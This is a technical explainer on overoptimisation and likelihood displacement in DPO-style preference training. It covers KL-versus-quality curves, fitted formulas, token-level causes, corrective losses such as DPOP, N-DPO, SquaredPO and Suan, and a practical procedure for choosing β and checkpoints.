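In the main study of this problem, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to imitate Reddit summaries, then applied DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They trained each of the 63 combinations of model size, method and β for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. They did not test KTO, but it can overoptimise too, as it did in the run by Guo and colleagues at β = 0.1 described earlier.

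For all three losses, lowering β let the policy move further from the reference model, and the win rate of its summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. DPO and SLiC runs with Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data gave similar curves, so the pattern isn't specific to Pythia or to summarisation.

Performance often began to decline early in training. With large KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best about a quarter of the way through the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. At a batch size of 128, they peaked after about 180 training steps, only about 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up.

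The researchers ran each setting only once, and a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so differences between neighbouring points on a curve mean little. The hump in the curve is credible because it recurs across losses, model sizes and a second dataset, but its exact position is uncertain.

DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO reached lower KL at the same β and its performance declined less, with little or no overoptimisation in the largest model. The lower KL is partly due to scaling, because the same β doesn't give IPO and DPO the same KL budget. The smaller decline is better evidence for IPO, but runs that stay at low KL also have less room to decline.

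At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger models did, produced worse summaries and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

Length accounts for only part of the problem. When the researchers added Park and colleagues' length term to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the curve changed shape but kept its hump, and the decline may have become worse. They also measured how well the length of newly written summaries predicted their implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs with smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a tight KL budget won't protect a model from length bias, so length bias has to be checked separately.

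For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs correlated much with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing, and it disappeared within each model size. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is therefore not a reliable way to find the best model.

### A formula for the hump

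Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on separate reward models:

```
R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)        where d = √KL
```

Here R is the gain in quality over the starting model, for which they used the GPT-4 win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. While d is small, the gain grows with distance. As d increases, the logarithm reduces the gain per unit of distance and eventually makes it negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

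```
a − b · log d − b = 0
d_peak = exp( a/b − 1 )
R(d_peak) = b · d_peak
```

With illustrative constants of a = 0.09 and b = 0.03, the gain peaks at d = e², or about 7.4. The table shows the gain in win rate at other distances, where 0.22 means 22 percentage points.

| KL divergence | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| 27 | 5.2 | 0.21 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.22 |
| 109 | 10.4 | 0.20 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 0.13 |
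| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve has the same proportions for any positive a and b. At half the peak's KL, the gain is 95% of its maximum, and at a quarter it is 85%. At twice the peak's KL, the gain is still 92% of its maximum, but at four times it is only 61%. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain, and overshooting by the same factor loses more.

The formula is much less useful for predicting where the peak will be. Raising a from 0.09 to 0.10 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 106, so a small error in a fit to a few low-KL runs could double the estimated budget.

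The evidence for this exact formula is also limited. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula did. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that the formula needs its logarithmic term.

### Why unseen responses can gain probability

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the hump to the problem described earlier, that the loss constrains only the compared responses. Their example has three possible responses and two opposed labels, one preferring y1 to y2 and the other y2 to y1. If the reference model writes y1 and y2 equally often, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that writes each of them half the time and never writes y3 but also, in the limit, a policy that always writes y3, which nobody has judged. Collecting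 more labels for y1 and y2 wouldn't solve this problem. The example doesn't depend on DPO's trouble with unanimous preferences, because the opposed labels make the best margin zero instead of infinite.

The general argument treats training as a regression in which the log-ratio of each possible response is an unknown. Each preference pair constrains the difference between two unknowns. Since there are vastly more possible responses than pairs, infinitely many policies can fit the data equally well, including some that favour unseen responses. *C2-DPO* (2025) illustrates this for a single pair. On a plot of the preferred response's probability against the dispreferred one's, the policies with the lowest loss form a straight line that runs down to where both probabilities are almost zero.

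The starting point, the network, the learning rate and the number of steps, rather than the pairs, determine where on that line the model ends up. This is why the stopping point has such a large effect.

Guo and colleagues locate the missing constraint by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. Up to a constant, the average loss over pairs of responses is

```
− β · average of [ s(y) · log π(y) ]
+ ½ · average of KL( 50:50 ‖ predicted win rate of y1 over y2 )
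```

Here s(y) is a response's average win rate minus ½. The upper term raises the probability of responses that tend to win and lowers the probability of those that tend to lose. The lower term pulls every predicted win rate towards 50%, where it was before training, and doesn't use the labels.

If the lower term covered every possible response, it would be zero only when the policy equalled the reference model. Guo and colleagues prove that, at any optimum of the resulting loss, unseen responses would keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes this term only on the stored pairs, so it is zero whenever the log-ratios of both responses in each pair change by the same amount, whatever happens to other responses.

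The restraint also weakens as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) expands the loss around the start of training, where every log-ratio gap is zero. One term in the expansion rewards larger gaps and another penalises their squares. The squared term pushes the policy in the same direction as a true KL penalty when the responses are sampled from the current policy. With stored responses, this holds only approximately, and only while the policy is still close to the reference model.

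They tested this on a problem with four possible responses, comparing the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the true KL gradient. The two agreed well at large β, but the agreement fell quickly at small β, and in some cases the gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The squared term is therefore least reliable as a substitute for a KL penalty at small β, where runs drift furthest from the reference model.

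Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest another reason why a small β is risky. A DPO-trained model's scores for the next token can be read as estimates of how well the response will turn out. The value of a partly written response then depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. The smaller β is, the more this value depends on the highest estimate.

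Suppose 100 next tokens are equally likely under the reference model and all have a true value of 0, but the model wrongly assigns one of them a value of 1. The value of the partial response is then β · log(0.99 + 0.01 · e^(1/β)). The mistake raises this value by only 0.02 at β = 1 but by 0.54 at β = 0.1, so a single bad estimate can make the partial response look much better than it is. This is a theoretical interpretation, and the Pythia experiments don't test it directly.

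The researchers observed probability moving to unseen sequences in a small artificial task. A recurrent network had to choose one of three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these and then gave it a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the network shifted a large share of its probability to sequences outside the pair, often to only a few of them. Further DPO runs at the same setting distributed the probability differently, as expected if the loss has many equally good solutions.

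One preference pair is extremely little data, so the experiment doesn't show how much probability a language model would shift. Such shifts aren't always harmful, because a model can only improve on the dataset by writing some responses that nobody compared. The toy task doesn't measure whether the new sequences were good or bad.

### Comparison with separate reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the formula that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later borrowed. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the scores from both models. The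 smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL.

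This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, in which the smallest policy overoptimised much sooner. A likely reason is that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model. If so, both studies found that weaker reward models are easier to overoptimise.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the true score depended on how much KL the policy had used, regardless of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it also holds for DPO, raising β and stopping earlier should work about equally well at the same KL. For example, an early checkpoint from a run at β = 0.01 should be about as good as the final model from a run at β = 0.1 with the same KL. One can test this by comparing two such checkpoints on one's own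 task.

They also found that the same amount of KL has different effects under different methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to overoptimise them. A safe KL budget for one method may therefore be too large or too small for another, including DPO, IPO and KTO.

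### Evidence from newer and larger models

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. They treated one reward model as the ground truth and used it both to label the pairs and to judge the results, so a mismatch between labeller and judge could not explain a decline. They trained for two passes over the data with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, most methods reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL rose. The peak came somewhat later than in the Pythia runs, but the pattern is the same, and the repeated runs make it unlikely to be noise.

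Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback using a version of DPO that adjusts β during training, and saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs. Quality and KL generally rose together, and both rose faster with larger adjustments to β. A higher KL isn't always a sign of trouble, especially with a stronger starting model and a moderate KL budget.

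*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes how performance changed with the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval (chat) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell as more were added. Scores on AIME 2024, a test of competition maths, had not levelled off by that point. The developers therefore tune dataset size along with the learning rate.

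A single average can hide such differences. The table shows scores for the chat versions of these models before and after the DPO stage.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.2 → 20.4 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 |
| 32B | 8.2 → 23.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 35.4 → 49.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

Both models improved greatly at maths and chat. But the smaller one became slightly worse at programming and the larger one lost 3 points on safety, even though the developers chose these checkpoints for their overall performance.

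The *Olmo 3* results show that the amount of training still matters at 32 billion parameters, but they don't include KL measurements, so they don't show the KL at which quality peaks. None of these newer studies plots quality against KL for a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Finding a good β

The best β depends on the data, the model and the code, and published values vary widely. Geng and colleagues tried β values of 5 and 10 and three learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in their study of response quality and quality gaps. Other projects use a β of 0.1 or less. Values as high as 5 are typical of the code mentioned earlier that averages over length. For two 200-token responses, a β of 5 on the per-token average has the same effect as a β of 0.025 on the total.

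A shortcut can reduce the number of training runs. The ideal policy for a different β is a blend of the ideal policy for the current β and the reference model. Tianlin Liu and colleagues used this to approximate other settings while generating text, and Lee and colleagues restate the formula:

```
next-token scores for β/λ   ≈   λ · (trained model's scores)  +  (1 − λ) · (reference model's scores)
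```

With a model trained at β = 0.05, λ = 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.1, and λ = 2 approximates β = 0.025, so one can judge responses at several strengths after a single run. The formula assumes that the trained model is the ideal policy for its β, which is not true of a badly overoptimised model. Using it also requires running both models for every token, so it is best for narrowing the range of β before training again at the chosen value.

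Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, uses the same approximation to choose β separately for each pair. It estimates how clearly the model would separate the two responses at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β. If either value would separate them better, the method uses it for that pair. Otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average of the chosen values becomes the starting β for the next step.

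On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, ε-DPO scored 46.4% against DPO's 40.3% with Llama 3 8B, and 35.6% against 26.8% with Mistral 7B. The gain on Arena-Hard with Mistral was much smaller, from 16.3% to 17.2%. Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of running DPO themselves, so differences in training may explain part of the gains.

It isn't settled which pairs should get a higher β. ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small implicit reward margins, where the model is unsure. An earlier method, β-DPO, raises it for batches with large margins. Both papers report better results than with a fixed β, so the reasons given for either rule may not explain the improvement. A well-tuned fixed β is the simpler place to start.

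### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

1. Set aside at least several hundred prompts that don't appear in the training data, and choose a judge that didn't label the training pairs. With 256 prompts the standard error of a win rate is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6.

2. Train at several widely spaced values of β. Lee and colleagues used 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 for their comparison of KL and quality, which is a reasonable first range if the code doesn't divide by length. Try at least two learning rates as well, because the learning rate also affects how far the policy drifts in a fixed number of steps.

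3. Save checkpoints within the first pass over the data, and save more of them near the beginning, for example at 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A run that saves only its final model can miss the peak entirely.

4. Sample responses from each checkpoint to the held-out prompts and average their log-ratios, without dividing by length. If four responses give 12, 3, 20 and 9, the estimated KL is 11 and d is 3.3. A real estimate needs hundreds of responses because the values vary so much.

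5. Have the judge compare these same responses with those of a fixed baseline. Plot the win rate against d, and record the average length and the scores on any skills the model must not lose.

6. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL among those whose quality is within the margin of error of the best. Then judge the leading candidates again on new prompts before making the final choice.

The KL estimate in step 4 must use newly sampled responses, because averaging the log-ratios of the dataset's responses leaves out whatever the policy has started to write instead. Papers also measure KL in different directions, so a budget from a paper is meaningful only with its direction. Lee and colleagues' training curves use the divergence of the reference model from the policy, which averages over the reference model's responses. If the reference model writes three responses equally often and the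 policy writes one of them 98% of the time and the others 1% each, the KL is 0.99 averaged over the policy's responses and 1.98 averaged over the reference model's.

The second round of judging in step 6 corrects for lucky results. Four values of β with seven checkpoints each give 28 candidates. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest win rate on 256 prompts would still be about 6 points above the true value, which is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

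An intermediate checkpoint may also differ from a run planned to end there, because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end and the checkpoint hasn't had that final phase. Once the best stopping point is clear, it is worth training again on that amount of data with a complete schedule. Varying the dataset size, as the Olmo developers do, also gives each run a complete schedule.

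If reinforcement learning will follow, the DPO checkpoint with the highest score may not be the best starting point. For the chat models, the Olmo developers limited the length difference between preferred and rejected responses to 100 tokens in part of their data. This made the answers shorter and lowered scores on maths tests after DPO. But reinforcement learning was then steadier and produced a better final model than it did from a higher-scoring checkpoint trained without length control. The developers ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal testing, and chose between the results at the end.

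## Watching whether preferred responses lose probability

Estimating KL divergence takes new samples, but a DPO run already computes the log-probabilities of the stored responses at every step, and these are also useful to monitor. The preferred responses often become less likely during training, along with the dispreferred ones, even as the loss keeps improving. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

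### How the loss improves while both responses fall

The table shows one preference pair before training and after two possible training runs, at β = 0.1.

| | Preferred response's log-probability | Dispreferred response's log-probability | Gap in log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −60 | −80 | 18 | 0.15 |
| Preferred response rises | −40 | −60 | 18 | 0.15 |

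When both log-probabilities fall, the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely (e^10). The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it is the same as if the preferred response had become 22,000 times more likely.

The response's probability was only about 2 × 10⁻²² to begin with, so losing it hardly matters. The effect on the model depends on which tokens became less likely. If the response has 100 tokens, a fall of 10 in log-probability could mean that each token became about 10% less likely, and the model may still write much the same answers. It could also mean that one token fell from 50% to 0.002%, in which case half the probability at that position goes to other tokens and the responses that continue from them.

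Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that a few tokens account for much of the fall in the probability of preferred responses. After DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response had typically fallen by about 10. They argue that this explains how a model can write better answers even though the preferred responses have become less likely.

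Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they have the same meaning. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

### Similar responses as a cause

If the model could set every token's score separately in every context, training on a single pair couldn't make the preferred response less likely. Training would raise the preferred token's score and lower the dispreferred token's score by the same amount, which always makes the preferred token more likely. Displacement must therefore come from parameters that different tokens and contexts share.

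Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, attributed the fall in preferred responses' probability to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Tokens before the difference have the same probability in both responses, so their probabilities cancel out of the loss, which therefore doesn't stop them from falling. Tokens after the difference appear in nearly identical contexts, but training raises their probability in the preferred response and lowers it in the other.

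To test this explanation, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In almost every group the preferred responses became more likely, and edit distance didn't predict the few small decreases. But UltraFeedback may contain few pairs of nearly identical responses, so this is weaker evidence about datasets made by editing responses.

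They also found displacement in pairs that share no tokens. They trained models to agree or disagree with a statement using a single token, then applied DPO to one prompt. The table shows the largest average fall over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of Yes |
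| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and other spellings of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yeah, and other spellings of Yes and No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | No, Never, Maybe, and other spellings of Sure |

The probability went to harmless variants when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when the two were similar, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had not had the initial imitation training.

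This happens because of how a network scores tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector and the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors. Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the vectors are (−2, 1) for No, (−3, 0) for Never and (2, 1) for Yes. The difference between No and Never is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of No by −1, Never by −3 and Yes by +3. The loss falls because No drops less than Never, but Yes gains the most.

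For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l)  −  H(y_w) · H(y_w)
```

H is the sum of the hidden states over a response's tokens, and the dots are inner products. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. If H is (3, 1) for the preferred response, a dispreferred response with (4, 1) gives a score of 3, and one with (1, 3) gives −4. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it predicts real training.

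The CHES score predicted displacement well. In every model tested on UltraFeedback, preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. Their log-probability fell sharply in the highest-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Computing the scores takes one pass over the data and no training. The basic score tends to be higher when the dispreferred response is longer, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter data.

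Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself, and labelled refusals as preferred, using a reward model to choose when both responses or neither were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, though it should have raised it. The rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on test prompts.

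For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training on them was much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs with no refusals, also lowered the refusal rate. Training on correctly labelled pairs can therefore still produce the wrong behaviour if the pairs don't contrast the behaviours that matter.

### Gradients and normalisation

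Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, propose that DPO pushes dispreferred responses down much harder than it pushes preferred ones up. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability:

```
(derivative for y_l) / (derivative for y_w)  =  − π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)
```

In the pair where both responses fell, the preferred one ends up about 490 million times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the derivative with respect to the dispreferred response's probability is larger in magnitude by the same factor. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. The dispreferred response's derivative is so large because a tiny change in a tiny probability is a large change in its logarithm.

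However, a log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. If the preferred token already has a probability of 96%, its log-probability can rise by only 0.04, so almost all of a large gap between the two tokens has to come from lowering the dispreferred one. Because the tokens share parameters, this can lower the preferred token's probability too.

Yan and colleagues showed this with a small network that chose among ten responses. The probability of the preferred responses first rose, then fell as the probability of the dispreferred ones approached zero and that of unseen responses increased.

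Their tests on real models are less conclusive. After DPO on maths problems, Baichuan2-13B got full marks on 37.1% of answers when it had written both responses in each training pair, and on 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. Before DPO it scored 32.2%. The dispreferred responses lost probability most slowly in the runs on the model's own responses, as the theory predicts. But changing the source of the responses also changes their quality and style. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the scores also differed little, at 47.5% and 46.6%.

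Im and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the normalising term, Z(x), which cancels out of the loss and leaves unseen responses unconstrained. This explains why the loss allows preferred responses to lose probability, but not why training moves them in that direction. The similarity between the preferred and rejected responses explains the direction better, so the two accounts are compatible.

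### When a fall is harmful

Some fall is expected even in a successful run. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses are then roughly what the reference model would write, so

```
average of log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )   ≈   − KL( π_ref ‖ π )
```

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the average log-ratio over the reference model's answers has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not the policy's answers improve. Suppose the reference model writes a good and a mediocre answer equally often, and training raises the good one to 80%. The average falls to −0.22, although the model is clearly better. The argument is weaker if the preferred responses come from another source and the reference model never learned to imitate them.

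In the Pythia experiments, win rates first rose as held-out preferred responses lost probability, then fell once their probability dropped too far. Win rates also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) similarly found that slightly lower likelihoods tend to make outputs more varied and help models generalise, while higher likelihoods go with better recall of facts.

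In a longer run, DPO made the model worse while preferred responses kept losing probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

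In extreme cases, a model can stop producing usable text. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank responses about driving by their average log-probability per token. On new lists of four responses, the model ranked the best one first 99.5% of the time. But 89% of the probability that other tokens lost went to a single meaningless token, "textt", which the model repeated in almost every sample.

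Training caused the collapse by adding a shift to all the hidden states of both preferred and dispreferred responses. In collapsing runs, the shift lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7 on average, so the loss barely counteracted it. Adding the same shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of equal size didn't.

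Standard DPO at β = 0.1 didn't collapse in Li and colleagues' tests, even with three times the usual training. Its gradient nearly vanishes once the margin reaches about 5, which for a 182-token response takes a log-probability gap of 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. An ordinary β is dangerous in code that averages log-probabilities over length. At β = 0.12, the same margin then takes a gap of about 42 per token. When they tested this averaged loss with a reference model, 99% of the samples were repetitive or nearly empty.

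Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is harmful depends on what the model writes instead. In ordinary instruction following, many other good answers can take its place, and Razin and colleagues suggest that the fall is often benign. The danger is greater when the alternatives include a clear opposite, such as complying with a harmful request instead of refusing it.

### Penalties that support the preferred response

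DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

```
L_DPOP = −log σ( β · [ gap − λ · max( 0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x) ) ] )
```

In the pair where both responses fell, the gap is 18 and the preferred response has lost 10. With λ = 5, DPOP's penalty is 50, so the margin becomes −3.2 and the loss rises from 0.15 to 3.24. Training then raises the preferred response's probability again. If the preferred response hasn't fallen, DPOP is the same as DPO.

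A simpler fix adds a supervised term, −λ · log π(y_w|x), which trains the model to imitate the preferred response. This term always pushes the response's probability up, even when that probability hasn't fallen.

Im and colleagues' N-DPO tries to preserve the combined probability of both responses. It averages log-probabilities over length in the DPO loss and adds the penalty

```
λ · ( log [ ( p(y_w) + p(y_l) ) / ( p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l) ) ] )²
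```

where p is the probability per token, π(y|x)^(1/length). If both responses in the worked pair have 100 tokens, the sum falls from 1.20 to 1.00 when both lose probability. With the dispreferred response at −80, the penalty would be zero only if the preferred response rose to about −29. The penalty therefore encourages the preferred response to gain as the other falls. It doesn't literally preserve the probability of unseen responses, because the true probabilities of the two stored responses are negligible.

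Im and colleagues compared these methods after one pass over UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent. The numbers in brackets are the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPOP | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
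| DPO with supervised term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

DPOP preserved knowledge and reasoning, which fits the earlier MMLU-Pro results where it beat DPO, but it lost all of DPO's improvement in chat. The supervised term had inconsistent effects and badly damaged Llama's chat performance, perhaps because UltraFeedback's preferred answers were worse than the ones Llama already wrote. N-DPO had the best chat score on all three models, but its developers ran the comparison.

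None of these penalties reliably prevents the collapse that Li and colleagues studied. After extended training of Llama 2 with their ranking loss, one rare token still received 71% of the displaced probability with the supervised term, 78% with N-DPO and 81% with DPOP. Supporting two stored responses doesn't stop a shift that affects every position. Penalising the shift directly prevented the collapse, with almost no loss of ranking accuracy.

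### Removing similar pairs or using them differently

In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised term on the full dataset also raised refusals, but by less. DPO worked without displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models.

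Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to learn from difficult pairs without a gradient. Their method, ComPO, trains normally on clear pairs. For pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods, it makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each change both raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update.

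A change that moved the worked pair from −50 and −52 to −50.3 and −53 would improve the DPO loss, but ComPO would reject it. Chen and colleagues report better length-corrected win rates with ComPO than with existing direct preference methods on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. ComPO and a CHES filter may single out different pairs, because two responses can have similar likelihoods without having similar hidden states.

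### Changing the loss itself

Pipano and colleagues start from the KL penalty in the original objective, which applies t · log t to each response's probability ratio t = π/π_ref. This function is lowest at t ≈ 0.37, not at t = 1. That does no harm if the penalty covers every response, but they prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the stored responses. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of every stored response, the best policy for that objective cuts each stored response to 37% of its original probability or less.

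They therefore require a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. This condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but they haven't proved it sufficient. Their choice, ½(log t)², is nonconvex and leads to a loss called SquaredPO, whose margin is

```
β · [ r_w · e^(−r_w)  −  r_l · e^(−r_l) ]        where r is a response's log-ratio
```

In the experiment on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over four passes. Preferred responses still lost probability, but much less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it.

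SquaredPO may be more stable largely because it changes the model less. At β = 0.01, a dispreferred log-ratio of −5 alone gives SquaredPO a margin of 7.4, while DPO would need a gap of 742 between the preferred and dispreferred log-ratios to reach the same margin. DPO after one pass also had the highest win rate in the experiment, so early stopping or a larger β might have worked equally well.

For safety data, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, combine a preference term that fades once the model ranks a pair correctly with a bounded pull towards the reference model:

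```
−log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ )  +  β · [ log cosh(r_w/2) + log cosh(r_l/2) ]
```

The preference term uses raw log-probabilities. With τ = 1, the worked pair starts with a weight of 0.05 because the model already favours the preferred response. If the initial log-probabilities were reversed, the weight would be 0.73. Once the two log-probabilities have fallen to −60 and −80, the weight is almost zero and the other term raises both again.

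Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight model families, using a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. DPO greatly reduced harmful answers but refused more harmless requests and wrote worse responses. IPO largely avoided those side effects but was only slightly safer than the model before preference training. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals or loss of quality. On Gemma 2, it also avoided DPO's large drop in the likelihood of preferred responses. The comparison gives Suan an advantage, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods.

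### What to log and when to act

The training code already has the log-probabilities it needs for these measurements:

- Plot the average log-ratios of preferred and dispreferred responses as separate lines, on both training and held-out pairs. The margin alone hides displacement.
- Record the total and the per-token average, the share of preferred responses that have fallen, and the largest fall of any token in each response.
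- In the answers sampled from each checkpoint, measure the behaviour that the data should teach, such as the refusal rate on unsafe and harmless prompts.
- Track the total probability of the model's k most likely next tokens and the entropy (spread) among them. Shi and colleagues found that declines in these two measures reliably signal falling performance.

The fall can begin late in training, so the whole curve matters. In *ACPO*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses under DPO rose at first, then dropped markedly after step 1,000.

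No particular size of fall is dangerous for every model and dataset, so the response should depend on how the likelihoods and the new samples change together:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses fall slightly while samples improve | Ordinary movement away from the reference model | Continue |
| Preferred responses keep falling while samples stop improving | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then try a larger β or less training |
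| The intended behaviour becomes rarer | Catastrophic displacement | Stop, and look for pairs whose responses both show the same behaviour |
| Ranking accuracy rises while samples become repetitive | Collapse onto a few tokens | Stop, and check whether the code averages over length |
| Preferred responses rise but samples get worse | Too much imitation of weak responses | Reduce the supervised term or improve the preferred responses |

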